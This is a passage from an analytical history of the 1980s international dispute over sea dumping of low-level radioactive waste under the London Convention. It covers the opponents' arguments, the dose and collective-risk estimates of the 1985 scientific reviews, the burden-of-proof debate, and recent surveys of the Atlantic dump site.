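The island states' opposition is hard to understand without the history of nuclear testing in the Pacific. The United States tested bombs at Bikini and Enewetak, in the Marshall Islands, from 1946 to 1958. It moved the people of Bikini off their atoll before the first test and later told them it was safe to return. In 1978 it moved those who had returned off the atoll again because they were taking in too much radioactivity from local food. Britain and the United States both tested at Christmas Island, which became part of Kiribati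 at independence in 1979. France was still testing at Moruroa, in French Polynesia, when the parties voted in 1983. Finn suggests that this history, particularly the resettlements, may be why every later nuclear proposal in the region was so controversial. Branch begins the history earlier, with the aircraft that took off from Tinian, in the Northern Marianas, to bomb Hiroshima.

The islanders' distrust had a factual basis. Officials from nuclear powers had assured islanders before that they were safe, and some of those assurances had turned out to be wrong. The three powers that had tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific were also defending sea dumping. This history did not establish whether dumping drums of contaminated filters was safe.

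Some claims were exaggerated, however. Branch writes that the United States dumped 100,000 curies of low-level waste at its Pacific sites between 1946 and 1970. The IAEA puts the total for American dumping in both the Atlantic and the Pacific at 3,496 TBq, or about 94,000 curies. Branch seems to have attributed the total for both oceans to the Pacific alone.

Fish mattered to Nauru and Kiribati at least as much as memory did. Nauru has 21 square kilometres of land. Kiribati has about 800, scattered over about 3.5 million square kilometres of ocean, and its people depend on the sea for food and much of their income. The two countries lie more than 3,000 kilometres from the proposed Japanese site, several times the distance between Spain and the Atlantic site. Their interests extended beyond their own coasts because tuna cross those distances and the first large operation in the Pacific would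 have made a second easier to approve.

A fishing economy can also lose money without anybody receiving a harmful dose, because customers may stop buying fish they fear is contaminated. In March 1954 fallout from an American test at Bikini fell on the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. When inspectors found contaminated fish in other catches, buyers stayed away and prices dropped. Calculations of radiation doses do not account for such losses. The practising states tended to regard these fears as a problem of public information, but people selling fish would lose money whether or not the fears were justified.

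Spain had a similar interest, since the Atlantic site lay nearly 700 kilometres from Galicia, its main fishing region. Spain ran its own nuclear reactors and had kept radioactive waste at a disused uranium mine in the south since the early 1960s, so its ministers could tell Britain that they were asking it to do only what Spain already did. Ireland had no reactors, gained nothing from the dumping, and lay roughly 800 kilometres from the site. It was already unhappy about the liquid waste that Britain piped into the Irish Sea. The Philippines, an archipelago with a large fishing population, faced the Pacific, where Japan had proposed a dump site.

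The Nordic states had a different reason for confidence. Sweden and Finland ran reactors and were planning repositories at home for their low-level waste. Sweden's, at Forsmark, lies in rock beneath the floor of the Baltic and is reached by tunnel from the shore. Denmark and Norway had no power reactors, and Iceland depended on fishing. A ban on sea dumping would burden this group very little, which explains why it could argue from principle and why it first proposed a ban from 1990, which would have given other countries time to build repositories like the one Sweden was already preparing.

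The coalition included governments with quite different interests, some of them committed to nuclear power, but they shared three arguments. None of these required proof that dumping had already harmed anyone.

One argument for the moratorium was that dumping could not be undone. Once the drums lay on the deep seabed, there was no practical way to correct a mistake. A store on land could also leak, but engineers could inspect it, repair it or move the waste. A pause was reversible, because a government that kept its drums on land for five years could still dump them if the studies found dumping safe.

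Supporters of dumping replied that slow dispersal was how the method was supposed to work, and that nobody needs to retrieve waste that does no harm. They added that a sealed repository on land is not easy to reopen either, and that storing waste while waiting exposes the workers who handle and guard it to some radiation. These replies weaken the argument for a permanent ban more than the argument for a pause, because irreversibility is a good reason to wait if the science is uncertain and storage is safe for a few years.

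The second argument was unequal benefit. Britain had the electricity, the medical isotopes and the weapons, while fishermen in Galicia or Kiribati took on whatever risk there was and received nothing in return. Since 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body whose recommendations most governments follow, had required that any practice involving exposure produce a net benefit, but this rule adds up gains and losses across everyone. That can be defended within one country, where a single government answers to both winners and losers and can compensate the losers. No government answered to both British electricity consumers and the islanders, so a practice with a small net benefit overall could still be a pure loss for the people with the least influence over the decision.

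The third was consent. The dumping state issued the permit, and no other party could veto it. European opponents belonged to the OECD and could at least raise objections in its consultations, but Kiribati and Nauru were not members. Nakagawa offered compliance with OECD conditions as a reassurance, but those conditions were written by a group of richer countries that included Japan and left out most of the people he wanted to reassure. The islanders nearest the site, in Guam and the Northern Marianas, were in an even weaker position. They were under American administration and had no votes of their own in the London Convention, and the United States voted against the suspension in both 1983 and 1985.

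Together, these arguments led to the rule that each country should keep its own waste. The rule puts the burden on the country that gets the benefit, and gives that country a reason to make less waste and store it well. It is hard on a small country with poor geology, which might do better to pay a willing neighbour with suitable rock to take its waste. Such a deal is consistent with the consent argument, because the neighbour would have agreed to it. The coalition objected to a state using a common sea without asking anyone's permission.

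The consent argument is also hard to limit. Almost every industry sends some pollution across a border, and very little could go on if every exposed state had a veto. Spain and the Nordic states did not propose giving other states such a veto over their own emissions. Their case is more convincing when the three arguments are combined, because few other sources of pollution shared all the features of dumping, which was deliberate, practically irreversible and avoidable, and brought no benefit to the people exposed.

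### A fixed pause and a decision by consensus

Canada accepted that the parties should stop dumping while they looked at the evidence, but it opposed stopping for an unlimited time or letting a majority settle the outcome. It wanted a suspension with an end date, followed by a decision that all the parties could support. It therefore voted for the 1983 suspension, which was expected to end, and against the open-ended one of 1985.

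There is a good practical case for this position. Britain could object to a ban and keep dumping, so outvoting it would look like a victory but change little in the Atlantic. An agreement that Britain had helped to write would cover British waste. A fixed date would also press the scientists to finish and assure the states that were dumping waste that a temporary request was not a disguised permanent ban.

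The weakness of a fixed suspension followed by a decision by consensus was that any state that practised dumping could withhold its agreement, wait for the suspension to run out and start again. This procedure, though it sounds neutral, would have favoured the states that wanted to dump, while an open-ended suspension favoured their opponents. The 1985 dispute between Canada and Spain was largely about which side would lose out if the parties failed to agree.

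Other governments accepted only parts of the Canadian position. West Germany and the Netherlands both voted for the open-ended text in 1985, evidently preferring an imperfect suspension to none. Portugal, which had an Atlantic coast, and Argentina, which had nuclear reactors, were closer to Canada in wanting the decision to rest on broad agreement.

### Where the positions part

The most visible disagreement was over the size of the risk, and research could do more to narrow it than any of the others. It did not divide the groups cleanly, since a Canadian official could think the risk small and still want a pause, and a Spanish minister could accept a very low estimate and still object to dumping off Galicia. Clear evidence of harm would have met Britain's own test for an amendment. Spain would have lost some of its reasons for objecting if dumping had clearly been shown to be safe, but people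 would still have been exposed without their consent and without a share of the benefit. Practising states that expected a favourable scientific report to end the dispute were therefore likely to be disappointed.

The burden of proof mattered because the evidence was incomplete. Britain wanted its opponents to demonstrate harm before anyone had to stop dumping, while the coalition wanted the dumping states to demonstrate safety before they continued. The two sides could therefore accept the same measurements and still reach opposite decisions. Canada's fixed pause would have postponed this question only until the pause ended.

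A dispute over who was entitled to decide lay behind both. Britain saw a majority with nothing to lose imposing costs on the few states that used the sea lawfully, while Kiribati and Nauru saw a few states imposing a risk on everyone else by issuing permits. Each side could say that others were deciding for it without its agreement. Canada favoured consensus, which protected Britain from being outvoted but didn't protect Kiribati from further permits. The treaty left this dispute open as well, because it allowed a two-thirds majority to change the rules but also allowed any outvoted state to exempt itself.

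## How large the radiological risk was

By September 1985, several groups had studied the size of the risk. A British review put the dose to the most exposed person at less than a thousandth of the international limit. The experts who reported to the treaty's parties calculated that past dumping would cause about 1,000 deaths or cases of severe harm over the next 10,000 years. These results are compatible because the British figure is for one person, while the experts' figure comes from adding up minute doses to everyone alive during those 10,000 years.

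### From the drum to the dose

Radiation protection measures waste in becquerels and doses to people in sieverts. A dose in sieverts is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, weighted by the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. Alpha particles count for twenty times as much as gamma rays that deposit the same energy. One sievert received at once can make a person ill, so the doses here are in millisieverts (thousandths, mSv) or microsieverts (millionths). People in Britain receive about 2 mSv a year on average from natural sources such as rock, food and cosmic rays. By 1985 the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended that members of the public receive no more than an additional 1 mSv a year from human activities other than medical treatment.

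Nobody could measure the dose from the dumped waste. Much of it lay in the future, since the drums had to corrode and the deep water had to rise before most of the radioactivity could reach anyone. Whatever did reach people was also too faint to distinguish from natural radioactivity, as Japan's plan for the Pacific illustrates. In *Ocean Disposal of Nuclear Wastes*, the law professor Jon Van Dyke describes how Japanese scientists modelled the North Pacific as a rectangular tank 12,000 kilometres long, 6,000 wide and 5 deep. If a year of Japan's planned full-scale dumping (3,700 TBq) spread evenly through that tank, each cubic metre would gain about a hundredth of a becquerel. The same cubic metre contains roughly 12,000 becquerels of natural potassium-40. This ratio of about a million to one explains why a laboratory could not have determined the size of the risk by testing fish from a market.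 It does not show that the dumping was safe, because waste does not spread evenly and a becquerel of plutonium does far more damage in the body than a becquerel of potassium.

Scientists therefore calculated the dose with a chain of models, each using the output of the one before. In *Deep-sea disposal*, a status report by IAEA and NEA staff, Hagen and Ruegger describe the chain for the Atlantic site.

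The modeller first estimates how fast seawater corrodes the drum and breaks down its lining, and how fast the contents then leach out. The Japanese scientists skipped this step by assuming that every drum would release all its contents as soon as it hit the bottom. Tests had shown that well-made drums survive the descent, so the assumption raised the estimate. Nobody knew by how much, because corrosion and leaching rates were hard to establish.

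The Japanese scientists next estimated how the ocean would carry radionuclides (radioactive atoms), which can stick to the mud on the seabed or stay in the water. Research suggested that many would stick to the mud near the drums, but the scientists assumed none would, again to avoid underestimating the risk. They also assumed slow sideways mixing, which keeps the contaminated water concentrated, and fast upward mixing, which brings it to the fish sooner. Oceanographers believe that in most areas bottom water mixes very slowly with the layers above.

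Researchers in the NEA's programme at the Atlantic site compared three ocean models, two that divide the sea into boxes and a simpler one that averages over a whole ocean basin. None gave consistently higher results for all radionuclides and all periods, so modellers cannot make every estimate cautious by choosing a single model. For its own calculations, the IAEA ran two models, one for the water near the release and one for the rest of the ocean, and used the higher of the two concentrations for each radionuclide.

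Living things then concentrate some elements from the water. A concentration factor of 100 means that a kilogram of fish holds as much of a radionuclide as 100 litres of the surrounding sea. The dose from eating that fish is a simple product:

yearly dose = becquerels per litre of seawater × concentration factor × kilograms eaten per year × sieverts per becquerel swallowed

Errors at each step of this calculation multiply. If the true concentration factor is ten times the assumed one, the true dose is ten times the estimate. According to Hagen and Ruegger, earlier modellers had given little documentation for the factors they chose, and in 1985 the IAEA published a literature review that relied on field measurements where possible. The Atlantic modellers also counted exposure from beaches, sea spray, salt and the water itself.

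In the last step, a modeller who wants to protect individuals estimates the highest dose anyone could receive, usually by imagining a group of people who eat a lot of seafood from the worst-affected waters. If that group is safe, everyone else is too. A modeller who wants to estimate total harm instead multiplies the average annual dose by the number of people and the number of years, which gives the collective dose in man-sieverts.

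### The most exposed person

Fred Holliday of the University of Durham chaired the British review, a committee of four that reported in 1984. According to Van Dyke, the committee reviewed the existing literature and estimated the maximum individual dose from past dumping at 0.8 microsieverts, about 0.04% of the natural dose a person in Britain receives in a year. If this is a yearly dose, as the comparison implies, it is 0.08% of the 1 mSv limit. An airline passenger receives about as much in ten minutes at cruising altitude.

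In December 1984 the government told Parliament that the report revealed "no evidence of harm to man or the natural environment", and that the models might overestimate rather than underestimate the risk. Hansard (1984) also records the team's view that some long-term natural processes remained uncertain. Van Dyke cited less reassuring passages. Holliday and his colleagues had not calculated a collective dose and called the total damage to health uncertain. They also noted that the people at risk might belong to a distant community with no direct benefit from Britain's nuclear programme. Although the individual dose was tiny, they recommended that Britain not resume dumping until the international reviews were complete, and that it examine the alternatives on land "as a matter of urgency".

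A five-member group chaired by Michael Bacon of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States reviewed radioactivity in the South Pacific for the region's environment programme. The group criticised the Japanese scientists' methods, especially their failure to compare sea disposal with the alternatives, but similarly concluded that Japan's plan raised no "significant" environmental safety issues. Other scientists, including some who generally supported sea dumping, had also criticised the Japanese assessment. Van Dyke thinks the assessment's weakness contributed to Japan's decision to shelve the project.

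The IAEA's definition of high-level waste provides a rough check on the individual dose, because the agency's experts derived it from a dose limit. They calculated how much of each radionuclide a country could release into an ocean basin each year without giving the most exposed person more than 1 mSv a year. They then divided those amounts by an assumed 100,000 tonnes of waste a year to get limits in becquerels per kilogram. Multiplying the limit for alpha emitters by the same tonnage gives 5,000 TBq a year. All the waste that European states dumped in the north-east Atlantic, over more than thirty years, contained less than 850 TBq of alpha emitters. On the agency's models, dumping never came near the rate that would have given anyone a dose of 1 mSv a year.

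That check is only approximate, because the IAEA's models did not describe any particular site. The experts disagreed about whether to assume that dumping would continue for 40,000 years or 1,000. They chose 1,000, though some wanted only 100 to 300 years, for which the models did not work. They also debated whether the limit should be 5 mSv instead of 1. The margin was so wide that neither choice affects the conclusion much.

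The experts also considered how much of the 1 mSv limit dumping should be allowed to use, since people also receive doses from other human activities. Proposals ranged from 0.01 to 0.5 mSv a year, some for a single site and others for dumping worldwide. The experts chose none of them, mainly because governments had never agreed on principles for limiting doses from any source that exposes the whole world's population. Holliday's figure was less than a tenth of the lowest proposal.

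Coastal discharges far exceeded dumping and had a much shorter path back to people. In 1984, Britain's rules allowed the Sellafield reprocessing plant to pipe up to 300,000 curies (11,100 TBq) of beta emitters a year into shallow water beside inhabited beaches, though actual discharges were lower.

### The NEA review and the Expert Panel

The NEA had to reassess the Atlantic site every five years, and its second review appeared in 1985. It drew on a research programme begun in 1981 that covered modelling, ocean currents, the chemistry of water and sediment, biology and radiological monitoring. Researchers placed current meters across the eastern Atlantic and took cores from the seabed. They also watched animals settle on dummy drums, inspected real drums recovered by research ships, and collected catch records from coastal fisheries and from a black scabbardfish fishery that operates as deep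 as 1,500 metres. Hagen and Ruegger say that none of the biological work on the drums had so far produced evidence of activity.

The reviewers concluded that, in terms of radiological protection, the site was suitable for another five years of dumping at up to ten times the average rate of 1978–82.

The reviewers came from countries that took part in the NEA's scheme, some of which were using the site. According to the foreword of the NEA's *Review of the continued suitability of the dumping site for radioactive waste* (1985), every reviewer accepted the conclusions except the expert from Denmark, whose reservations appear in an annex.

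The Expert Panel reported to the treaty's parties rather than to the dumping states' own organisation. Its members were independent scientists. They had a draft ready in early 1985, and the Expanded Panel, which included scientific representatives of the parties, reviewed it in London in June. Like Holliday's group, the panel reviewed existing research and took no new measurements. It also based many of its conclusions, including the collective dose, on the NEA's review. The two 1985 reports are therefore less independent of each other than they appear, and a mistake in the NEA's model of the Atlantic would have carried over into the panel's estimate of harm.

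According to Van Dyke, the panel estimated that the dumping already done in the north-east Atlantic would cause 1,000 additional cases of death or severe harm over the next 10,000 years. Each further year of dumping at the average 1978–82 rate would add 100. Natural background radiation would cause 2 billion such cases over the same period. The panel called its figures small by comparison, and they were also lower than those for fallout from past weapons tests.

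### One case in ten years

A thousand cases worldwide over 10,000 years is an average of one every ten years. Readers can work out the dose this implies for each person from the panel's comparison with natural background radiation.

Dumping accounts for 1,000 cases and natural background for 2 billion, so the average dose from dumping must be one two-millionth of the average natural dose. If the natural dose is 2 mSv a year, the dose from dumping is 0.001 microsieverts a year. If ten billion people are alive at any time, their collective dose from the dumped waste is 10 man-sieverts a year, or 100,000 man-sieverts over 10,000 years.

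To get from dose to deaths, radiation scientists multiply by a risk coefficient. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert:

100,000 man-sieverts × 0.01 deaths per man-sievert = 1,000 deaths

The population and the coefficient are assumptions, but together they also reproduce the panel's 2 billion cases from natural background. A population of six billion and a coefficient of 1.65%, the commission's value when serious hereditary effects in the next two generations are included, would fit about as well. The collective dose would then be about 60,000 man-sieverts, and the number of cases would still be roughly 1,000.

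Someone who received the average dose for eighty years would have a less than one in a billion chance of dying from the dumped waste. The table lists the yearly doses and the chance of a fatal cancer from one year's exposure, calculated at a risk of 1% per sievert.

| Yearly dose | Microsieverts | Chance of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, from past dumping (derived from the panel's figures) | 0.001 | 1 in 100 billion |
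| Most exposed person, from past dumping (Holliday's review) | 0.8 | 1 in 125 million |
| Lowest cap on dumping that experts proposed to the IAEA | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Highest cap proposed | 500 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Limit for members of the public | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Natural background in Britain | 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

By the same calculation, five years of dumping at the NEA's ceiling, ten times the earlier rate, would add 5,000 cases if harm rises in proportion to the amount dumped. On the same assumption, the most exposed person would receive about 5 microsieverts a year from past and new dumping together, or half a percent of the limit. A reviewer could reasonably call the site suitable because individual doses were so low, even though a government could as reasonably reject it because of the total number of cases.

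Denmark counted cases, so it could cite severe harm to people from the same report that the states practising dumping found reassuring. Those states could not call the number an invention of campaigners.

It is hard to know how seriously to take this number, because the risk coefficient came mostly from people who had received large doses, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Applying it to a billionth of a sievert requires assuming that risk falls in direct proportion to dose and that no dose is too small to carry some risk. No study could test this assumption at such doses. By the panel's figures, natural radiation causes about 200,000 cases a year, and one extra case a decade would be undetectable among them.

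Radiation protection still assumes that harm is proportional to dose, because the assumption is simple and probably errs on the safe side. Governments that use it to set limits for nuclear workers cannot easily reject it when it leads to an unwelcome estimate of deaths. There is also a moral case for counting such estimated deaths. If an action kills one person, the fact that the victim is one of ten billion and will never be identified does not excuse it.

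A sum over 10,000 years depends on guesses about how many people will live, what they will eat and whether they will be able to cure cancer. The commission itself later advised, in its 2007 recommendations, against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses to very large populations over long periods. By then it had also raised the coefficient for fatal cancer to about 5% per sievert, which would multiply the panel's figure for past dumping by roughly five, but also the figure for natural background.

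The figures estimate the harm to expect if harm is proportional to dose and the ocean models are right, so Van Dyke overstated them when he wrote that they show the harm that ocean disposal "will" cause. His proposal to use them for comparison was more justified, because a collective dose can help a government choose between two disposal sites for the same drums. That comparison would have required the corresponding figure for burial on land, which the parties did not have.

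### What the panels did not find

The Expert Panel was not asked to judge whether the protection implied by its figures was acceptable, and it did not do so. Van Dyke regarded acceptability as a political judgement, to be made by all the countries concerned after weighing the benefits and the other ways of disposing of waste. Scientists could report that the most exposed person would receive less than a thousandth of the dose limit, but their task did not include deciding whether fishermen who gained nothing from the waste should accept even that dose.

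The most quoted sentence from the 1985 review is that there were "no scientific or technical grounds" for treating sea dumping differently from other options. Sources disagree about which panel it came from. Sjoblom and Linsley, writing for the IAEA in 1994, attribute it to the Expanded Panel. According to the report of the Ninth Consultative Meeting, it came from the Expert Panel, and the Expanded Panel did not wholly accept it. The report deserves more weight on this point because it was written at the time, nine years before the article. The parties' own scientists gave their views through the Expanded Panel, so a government that quoted the sentence as that panel's agreed view overstated the support for it.

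The sentence also has a narrower meaning than some people have given it. In full, it concerns what happens "when applying internationally accepted principles of radiation protection to radioactive waste disposal". Read this way, it means that the same principles should govern disposal at sea and on land, with the same dose limits and the same duty to justify exposure. It does not mean that sea disposal is at least as safe as a good repository on land.

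The Expanded Panel recognised deficiencies in the information needed for a "rigorous and precise assessment" of the consequences, according to the preamble to the parties' resolution, printed in IMO's *Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea*. Van Dyke found the same caution in all the groups of scientists he surveyed. They wanted more monitoring, more baseline studies so that later researchers could tell a change from natural variation, and more research on how radionuclides behave in sediment. They also acknowledged that no one had studied some of the routes by which radionuclides could return to people.

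Unstudied exposure routes are a greater concern than uncertain numbers. If a concentration factor is too low by a factor of ten, the peak individual dose is still below 1% of the limit, and reaching the limit would take an error of more than a factor of a thousand. The error from a missing route can't be bounded this way because there is no first estimate to correct. For example, animals that feed at depth and move upwards could carry radionuclides towards the surface faster than the water does. The NEA's biologists studied a theoretical food chain of this kind. Because the margin below the limit is so wide, such a route is unlikely to have endangered anybody, but it would have changed the collective dose, for which there is no safe level.

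According to Sjoblom and Linsley, the parties at the Ninth Consultative Meeting generally agreed that the scientists had shown neither that dumping was environmentally dangerous nor that it was harmless. This is a fair description of the evidence, but it leaves out how lopsided the evidence was. The estimates of individual dose were all far below the limit, and no industrial activity could be proved harmless.

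### Nauru's paper and its critics

In 1983, two years before the panels reported, Nauru submitted a technical paper to the parties making a scientific case against dumping. This was an achievement for a country of a few thousand people with no nuclear research establishment of its own. The coalition was now contesting the science as well as appealing to history and fairness.

Scientists rebutted the paper, including one who objected to how it used his own results. His objection was embarrassing because readers without training in oceanography have to rely on a paper's references. Some of the paper's claims may still have been right, but Nauru could no longer seem to be reporting what independent experts had found, and Britain could say with more confidence that nobody had made out a case under Article XV.

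Davis (1986) made a similar argument from broken containers in a *Los Angeles Times* article, *Putting the Future at Risk in Oceans of Nuclear Waste*. The article said that the United States and other nuclear nations had "simply dumped" their early waste. Studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency had since shown that containers had imploded or crumbled. Their contents had escaped into the sediment, where they could enter the food chain.

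The observation about the containers is important and justified distrust of any official who had suggested that the drums would keep the waste in, but it is a weak objection to the dose estimates. The operators had never expected the drums to last, and the models already allowed for crumbled ones. The dispute should have been about the movement of radionuclides from sediment to seafood, because "free to enter" could mean anything from a few atoms to a harmful dose. Critics needed evidence beyond broken drums that radionuclides were reaching people faster or in larger amounts than the modellers had assumed.

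The defenders of dumping had few deep-sea measurements with which to prove the critics wrong. Scientists were contradicting one another, and most governments could not judge between them, so it was sensible to ask a panel to review the evidence. The panel's estimates satisfied neither side. They did not support alarm about individual doses, but they gave opponents of dumping an official number of expected deaths that would stand even if Nauru's paper was rebutted.

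### The Atlantic site since the ban

Monitoring became sparse after dumping ended for good. OSPAR, the commission that oversees the treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic, records only a limited number of international research expeditions to the dump sites since 1995, which detected releases of some radionuclides. *2026 NODSSUM research cruise to historic dump site of low-level radioactive waste* (2026), an OSPAR note on a recent cruise, explains that the drums, which would eventually fail, were used to hold the waste while the short-lived radionuclides decayed. OSPAR also describes the amount dumped as relatively minor compared with other man-made sources in the region, such as fallout from weapons tests.

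The French national research centre, CNRS, now leads a much closer survey, the NODSSUM project (Nuclear Ocean Dump Site Survey and Monitoring), which sent its first expedition in the summer of 2025. According to *Unprecedented mapping of radioactive barrels in the North-East Atlantic*, by the CNRS institute IN2P3, the scientists mapped 3,355 barrels over 163 square kilometres, at a depth of nearly 5,000 metres. An unmanned submersible made 16 dives to record the barrels' condition. The team also brought back 5,000 litres of water, 345 sediment cores and 34 fish and crustaceans.

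CNRS's *Radioactive waste dumped in the Atlantic* (2026) puts the number of barrels in the north-east Atlantic at more than 200,000, so the 2025 survey located fewer than 2% of them. The barrels lie far apart, at about 20 per square kilometre, so finding them and sampling beside them is slow.

The second expedition ended on 28 June 2026. This time scientists went down themselves, in the submersible *Nautile*, which made 20 dives to more than 4,700 metres and collected water, mud and animals from beside several drums. Subatech, one of the participating laboratories, gives the first results in *NODSSUM* (2026). The condition of the drums varies greatly. Fish, anemones and crustaceans have settled on and around them, and the scientists also found plastic and industrial rubbish. They have detected no significant environmental contamination "at this stage".

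Some press coverage gave a different impression. The Week's *200K barrels of radioactive waste are leaking in the Atlantic* presents the leak as fact in its headline, though the article says only that waste "may be slowly seeping" out. The headline is probably right that the barrels are leaking, given the earlier detections that OSPAR reports and the purpose of the drums. It is misleading if readers take a leak as evidence of danger, or as a discovery that overturns what the experts believed in 1985.

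The French result is encouraging but preliminary. It is based on dives to a few of some 200,000 drums, and *Nautile*'s crew may not have reached the oldest or the most radioactive ones. The scientists also have not finished the laboratory work needed to detect faint traces of plutonium and americium against the background that weapons tests left in the same mud.

Even complete results can test only part of the calculation. They can show how quickly drums fail after forty years or more, how far radionuclides travel through the sediment and whether animals nearby take them up. If most of the plutonium is still within a few metres of the drums, the modellers who assumed that none would bind to the seabed overestimated the dose for this period. The panel's 1,000 cases depend mostly on how much radioactivity from the deep Atlantic will reach people's food over the remaining thousands of years,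 which no expedition can observe. Subatech expects the analyses over the months after the cruise, and later expeditions are to map the sites in three dimensions and take samples closer to the drums.

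## Who had to prove what

In September 1985 the parties generally agreed that the scientists had shown neither that dumping was dangerous nor that it was harmless. This meant that dumping could resume if opponents had to prove danger, but it was a reason to stop if the dumping states had to prove safety. The parties therefore spent much of the next eight years arguing about who carried the burden of proof.

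### Two readings of the treaty

Britain held that a state proposing an amendment had to prove harm. The parties had agreed in 1972 to put all but high-level radioactive waste in Annex II, and Article XV required a scientific or technical basis for moving it out of that annex. Ireland and the Caribbean island state of Saint Lucia held that a state putting radioactive material into a shared sea had to prove that this was safe before anyone else had to prove anything.

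Article XV partly supports Britain's position. It deals with changes to the lists, and whoever wants to change an agreed text normally has to give a reason. But Britain read more into the article than it contains. It requires amendments to rest on "scientific or technical considerations" and does not mention harm or proof. A well-documented gap in knowledge about how plutonium moves through deep-sea mud is also a scientific consideration.

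The two-meeting procedure for amendments, which the parties had adopted in 1980 as resolution LDC.10(V), also bears on the dispute. The interval between the meetings gave governments time to examine the evidence behind a proposal, which suggests that they expected the proposer to bring some. A timetable doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, though. Britain was also badly placed to treat LDC.10(V) as law, since it was a resolution of a Consultative Meeting, like the 1983 suspension that British ministers had dismissed as merely voluntary. (A meeting does have more authority over its own procedure than over what its members do at sea.)

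Ireland and Saint Lucia could draw on other parts of the treaty. Article I covers matter "liable" to create hazards, which is a lower threshold than known harm. Under Article IV, a government may issue a permit only after carefully considering the factors listed in Annex III, including prior studies of the dump site and the practical availability of disposal on land. In 1989 the parties tightened Annex III to require governments to consider also whether they had an adequate scientific basis for assessing the waste's effects on marine life and human health.

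All these duties fall on the state that wants to dump. Ireland saw it as a problem that the same state decided whether it had fulfilled them.

Each side was therefore right about a different decision. Article XV governs changes to the lists, while Articles I and IV govern individual permits. If the parties had fully accepted the Irish principle, permits for radioactive waste would have become hard to justify, but the waste would have stayed in Annex II.

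Britain's rule also protects whatever the lists contain at the time. In 1983 the lists allowed the dumping of low-level waste, so the rule protected that right. Once Annex I covered all radioactive waste, a government that wanted to dump it would have to propose an amendment and, by Britain's own argument, supply the scientific case.

### The question the parties asked in 1985

In the fourth paragraph of their 1985 resolution, the parties asked for studies of "whether it can be proven" that dumping will not harm people or the sea. Britain had been asking whether anyone could prove that dumping was harmful. Inconclusive evidence would count against dumping under the parties' question, but in its favour under Britain's.

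The paragraph does not quite put the burden of proof on the dumping states. The parties asked for a study of whether such proof was possible, but did not resolve to keep dumping suspended until someone provided it. Even so, they had shifted the inquiry from whether dumping was harmful to whether it was safe, over the opposition of Britain, the United States and France.

IMO's *Resolution LDC.21(9)* is stricter about harm to people than about harm to the sea, because damage to the marine environment counts only if it is "significant", while the phrase about harm to human life has no such qualification. Read literally, the dumping states had already failed this test, because the Expert Panel had estimated 1,000 cases of death or severe harm. If every dose carries some risk, dumping even a single drum would fail it too. But if harm meant a dose above the international limit for members of the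 public, the dumping states passed easily, since the most exposed person received less than a thousandth of that limit. The parties did not specify which they meant, so oceanographic research could not have produced an answer that both sides accepted.

The parties gave further grounds in the preamble. They noted growing public concern, particularly among people living near present or potential dump sites, and cited Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm declaration, which requires states to ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. They wrote that dumping "may adversely affect" such areas in contravention of that principle. Principle 21 concerns damage, but the parties extended it to damage that might occur, which was close to the position of Ireland and Saint Lucia.

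The coalition's most useful passage came from the scientists on the Expert Panel, who had observed that social, economic, scientific and technological factors are hard to measure on one scale, especially where the social factors cross borders. The panel added that social and related factors "may outweigh" purely scientific and technical ones in the end. The parties accepted both points in the preamble. Britain could not easily dismiss the second point as politics, as it could have if Spain had written it, because it came from independent experts whose review Britain had requested.

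The panel's remark, which seems broader when quoted alone, concerns the comparison between disposal options, such as the seabed and a repository on land. A government choosing between the two might reasonably pick the one with slightly higher doses because the people exposed had agreed to it. The parties thus accepted that social factors might decide the comparison between land and sea, while noting in the next line of the preamble that no such comparison had been made.

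### Whether anyone could supply the proof

Supporters of dumping objected that nobody can prove an activity will never harm anyone. Coastal nuclear plants and coal-fired power stations would fail such a test, and so would burial on land, where much of the waste would otherwise go. A government that requires proof of harmlessness for only one option has in effect chosen the other, which may be more dangerous.

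Ordinary regulation partly answers this objection. A company must satisfy a regulator that a drug or nuclear reactor is safe enough before selling or starting it. Britain required such proof from its own nuclear operators, so it had little basis for calling the arrangement absurd. Applicants can meet the demand because the regulator sets a standard short of certainty.

The parties took a first step toward such a standard when they asked the IAEA, in the fifth paragraph of the resolution, to set upper limits on the dose from dumping. With a limit in place, a dumping state could have tried to show that its doses stayed below it. By the British estimate, they would have been well below any limit then proposed. But the agency's experts had already considered several limits without choosing one.

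Britain's demand that opponents prove harm was just as hard to meet. Even if the panel was right about the harm, the harm was too small to detect, and no opponent could ever have proved it by pointing to a victim. A rule that allows dumping until someone demonstrates such harm allows it permanently. Neither side could meet the burden of proof that the other wanted to impose, so the choice of who carried it would effectively decide the dispute.

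The point about land is harder to answer. The coalition could reply that it had asked for a comparison in the third paragraph, and that storing waste on land for a few years kept both options open. That reply justifies a pause, but it justifies a permanent ban only if the comparison is made and favours land, or if reasons other than dose are enough.

Canada and others also complained that the list of studies made a temporary suspension open-ended. In its harshest form, the complaint was that the majority had tied the suspension to a question science could not answer, so that it would never end. On this view, the majority had effectively obtained a ban with 25 votes, one fewer than it needed for an amendment.

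This reading goes further than the resolution's text. The suspension was to last until the studies were complete, whatever they found. If a panel had reported that harmlessness could not be proven, it would have completed its task and the suspension would have lapsed. Governments also lost no rights in the meantime, since the resolution was not binding.

The complaint was stronger in practice, because the parties would decide together when the studies were complete, and the majority had no reason to hurry. The studies ended after eight years, which is long for a pause, but they did not go on for ever as predicted.

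### IGPRAD

At their Tenth Consultative Meeting in 1986, the parties assigned the studies to IGPRAD, the Intergovernmental Panel of Experts on Radioactive Waste Disposal. IGPRAD had a much wider remit than the 1985 Expert Panel, a group of independent scientists who had been given a technical question to answer. The suspension would now last until IGPRAD's final report.

The panel divided into two working groups. One took the political, legal, economic and social questions, and the other took the scientific and technical ones. The IAEA wrote several papers for the second group. Sjoblom and Linsley, the two IAEA staff members who described the process in 1994, single out three as the most important:

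- *Estimation of Radiation Risk at Low Dose* (1990), on the assumption behind the panel's estimate of deaths;
- *Low-level Radioactive Waste Disposal* (1990), an evaluation of existing reports that compared disposal at sea and on land;
- *Risk Comparisons Relevant to Sea Disposal of Low-Level Radioactive Waste* (1993).

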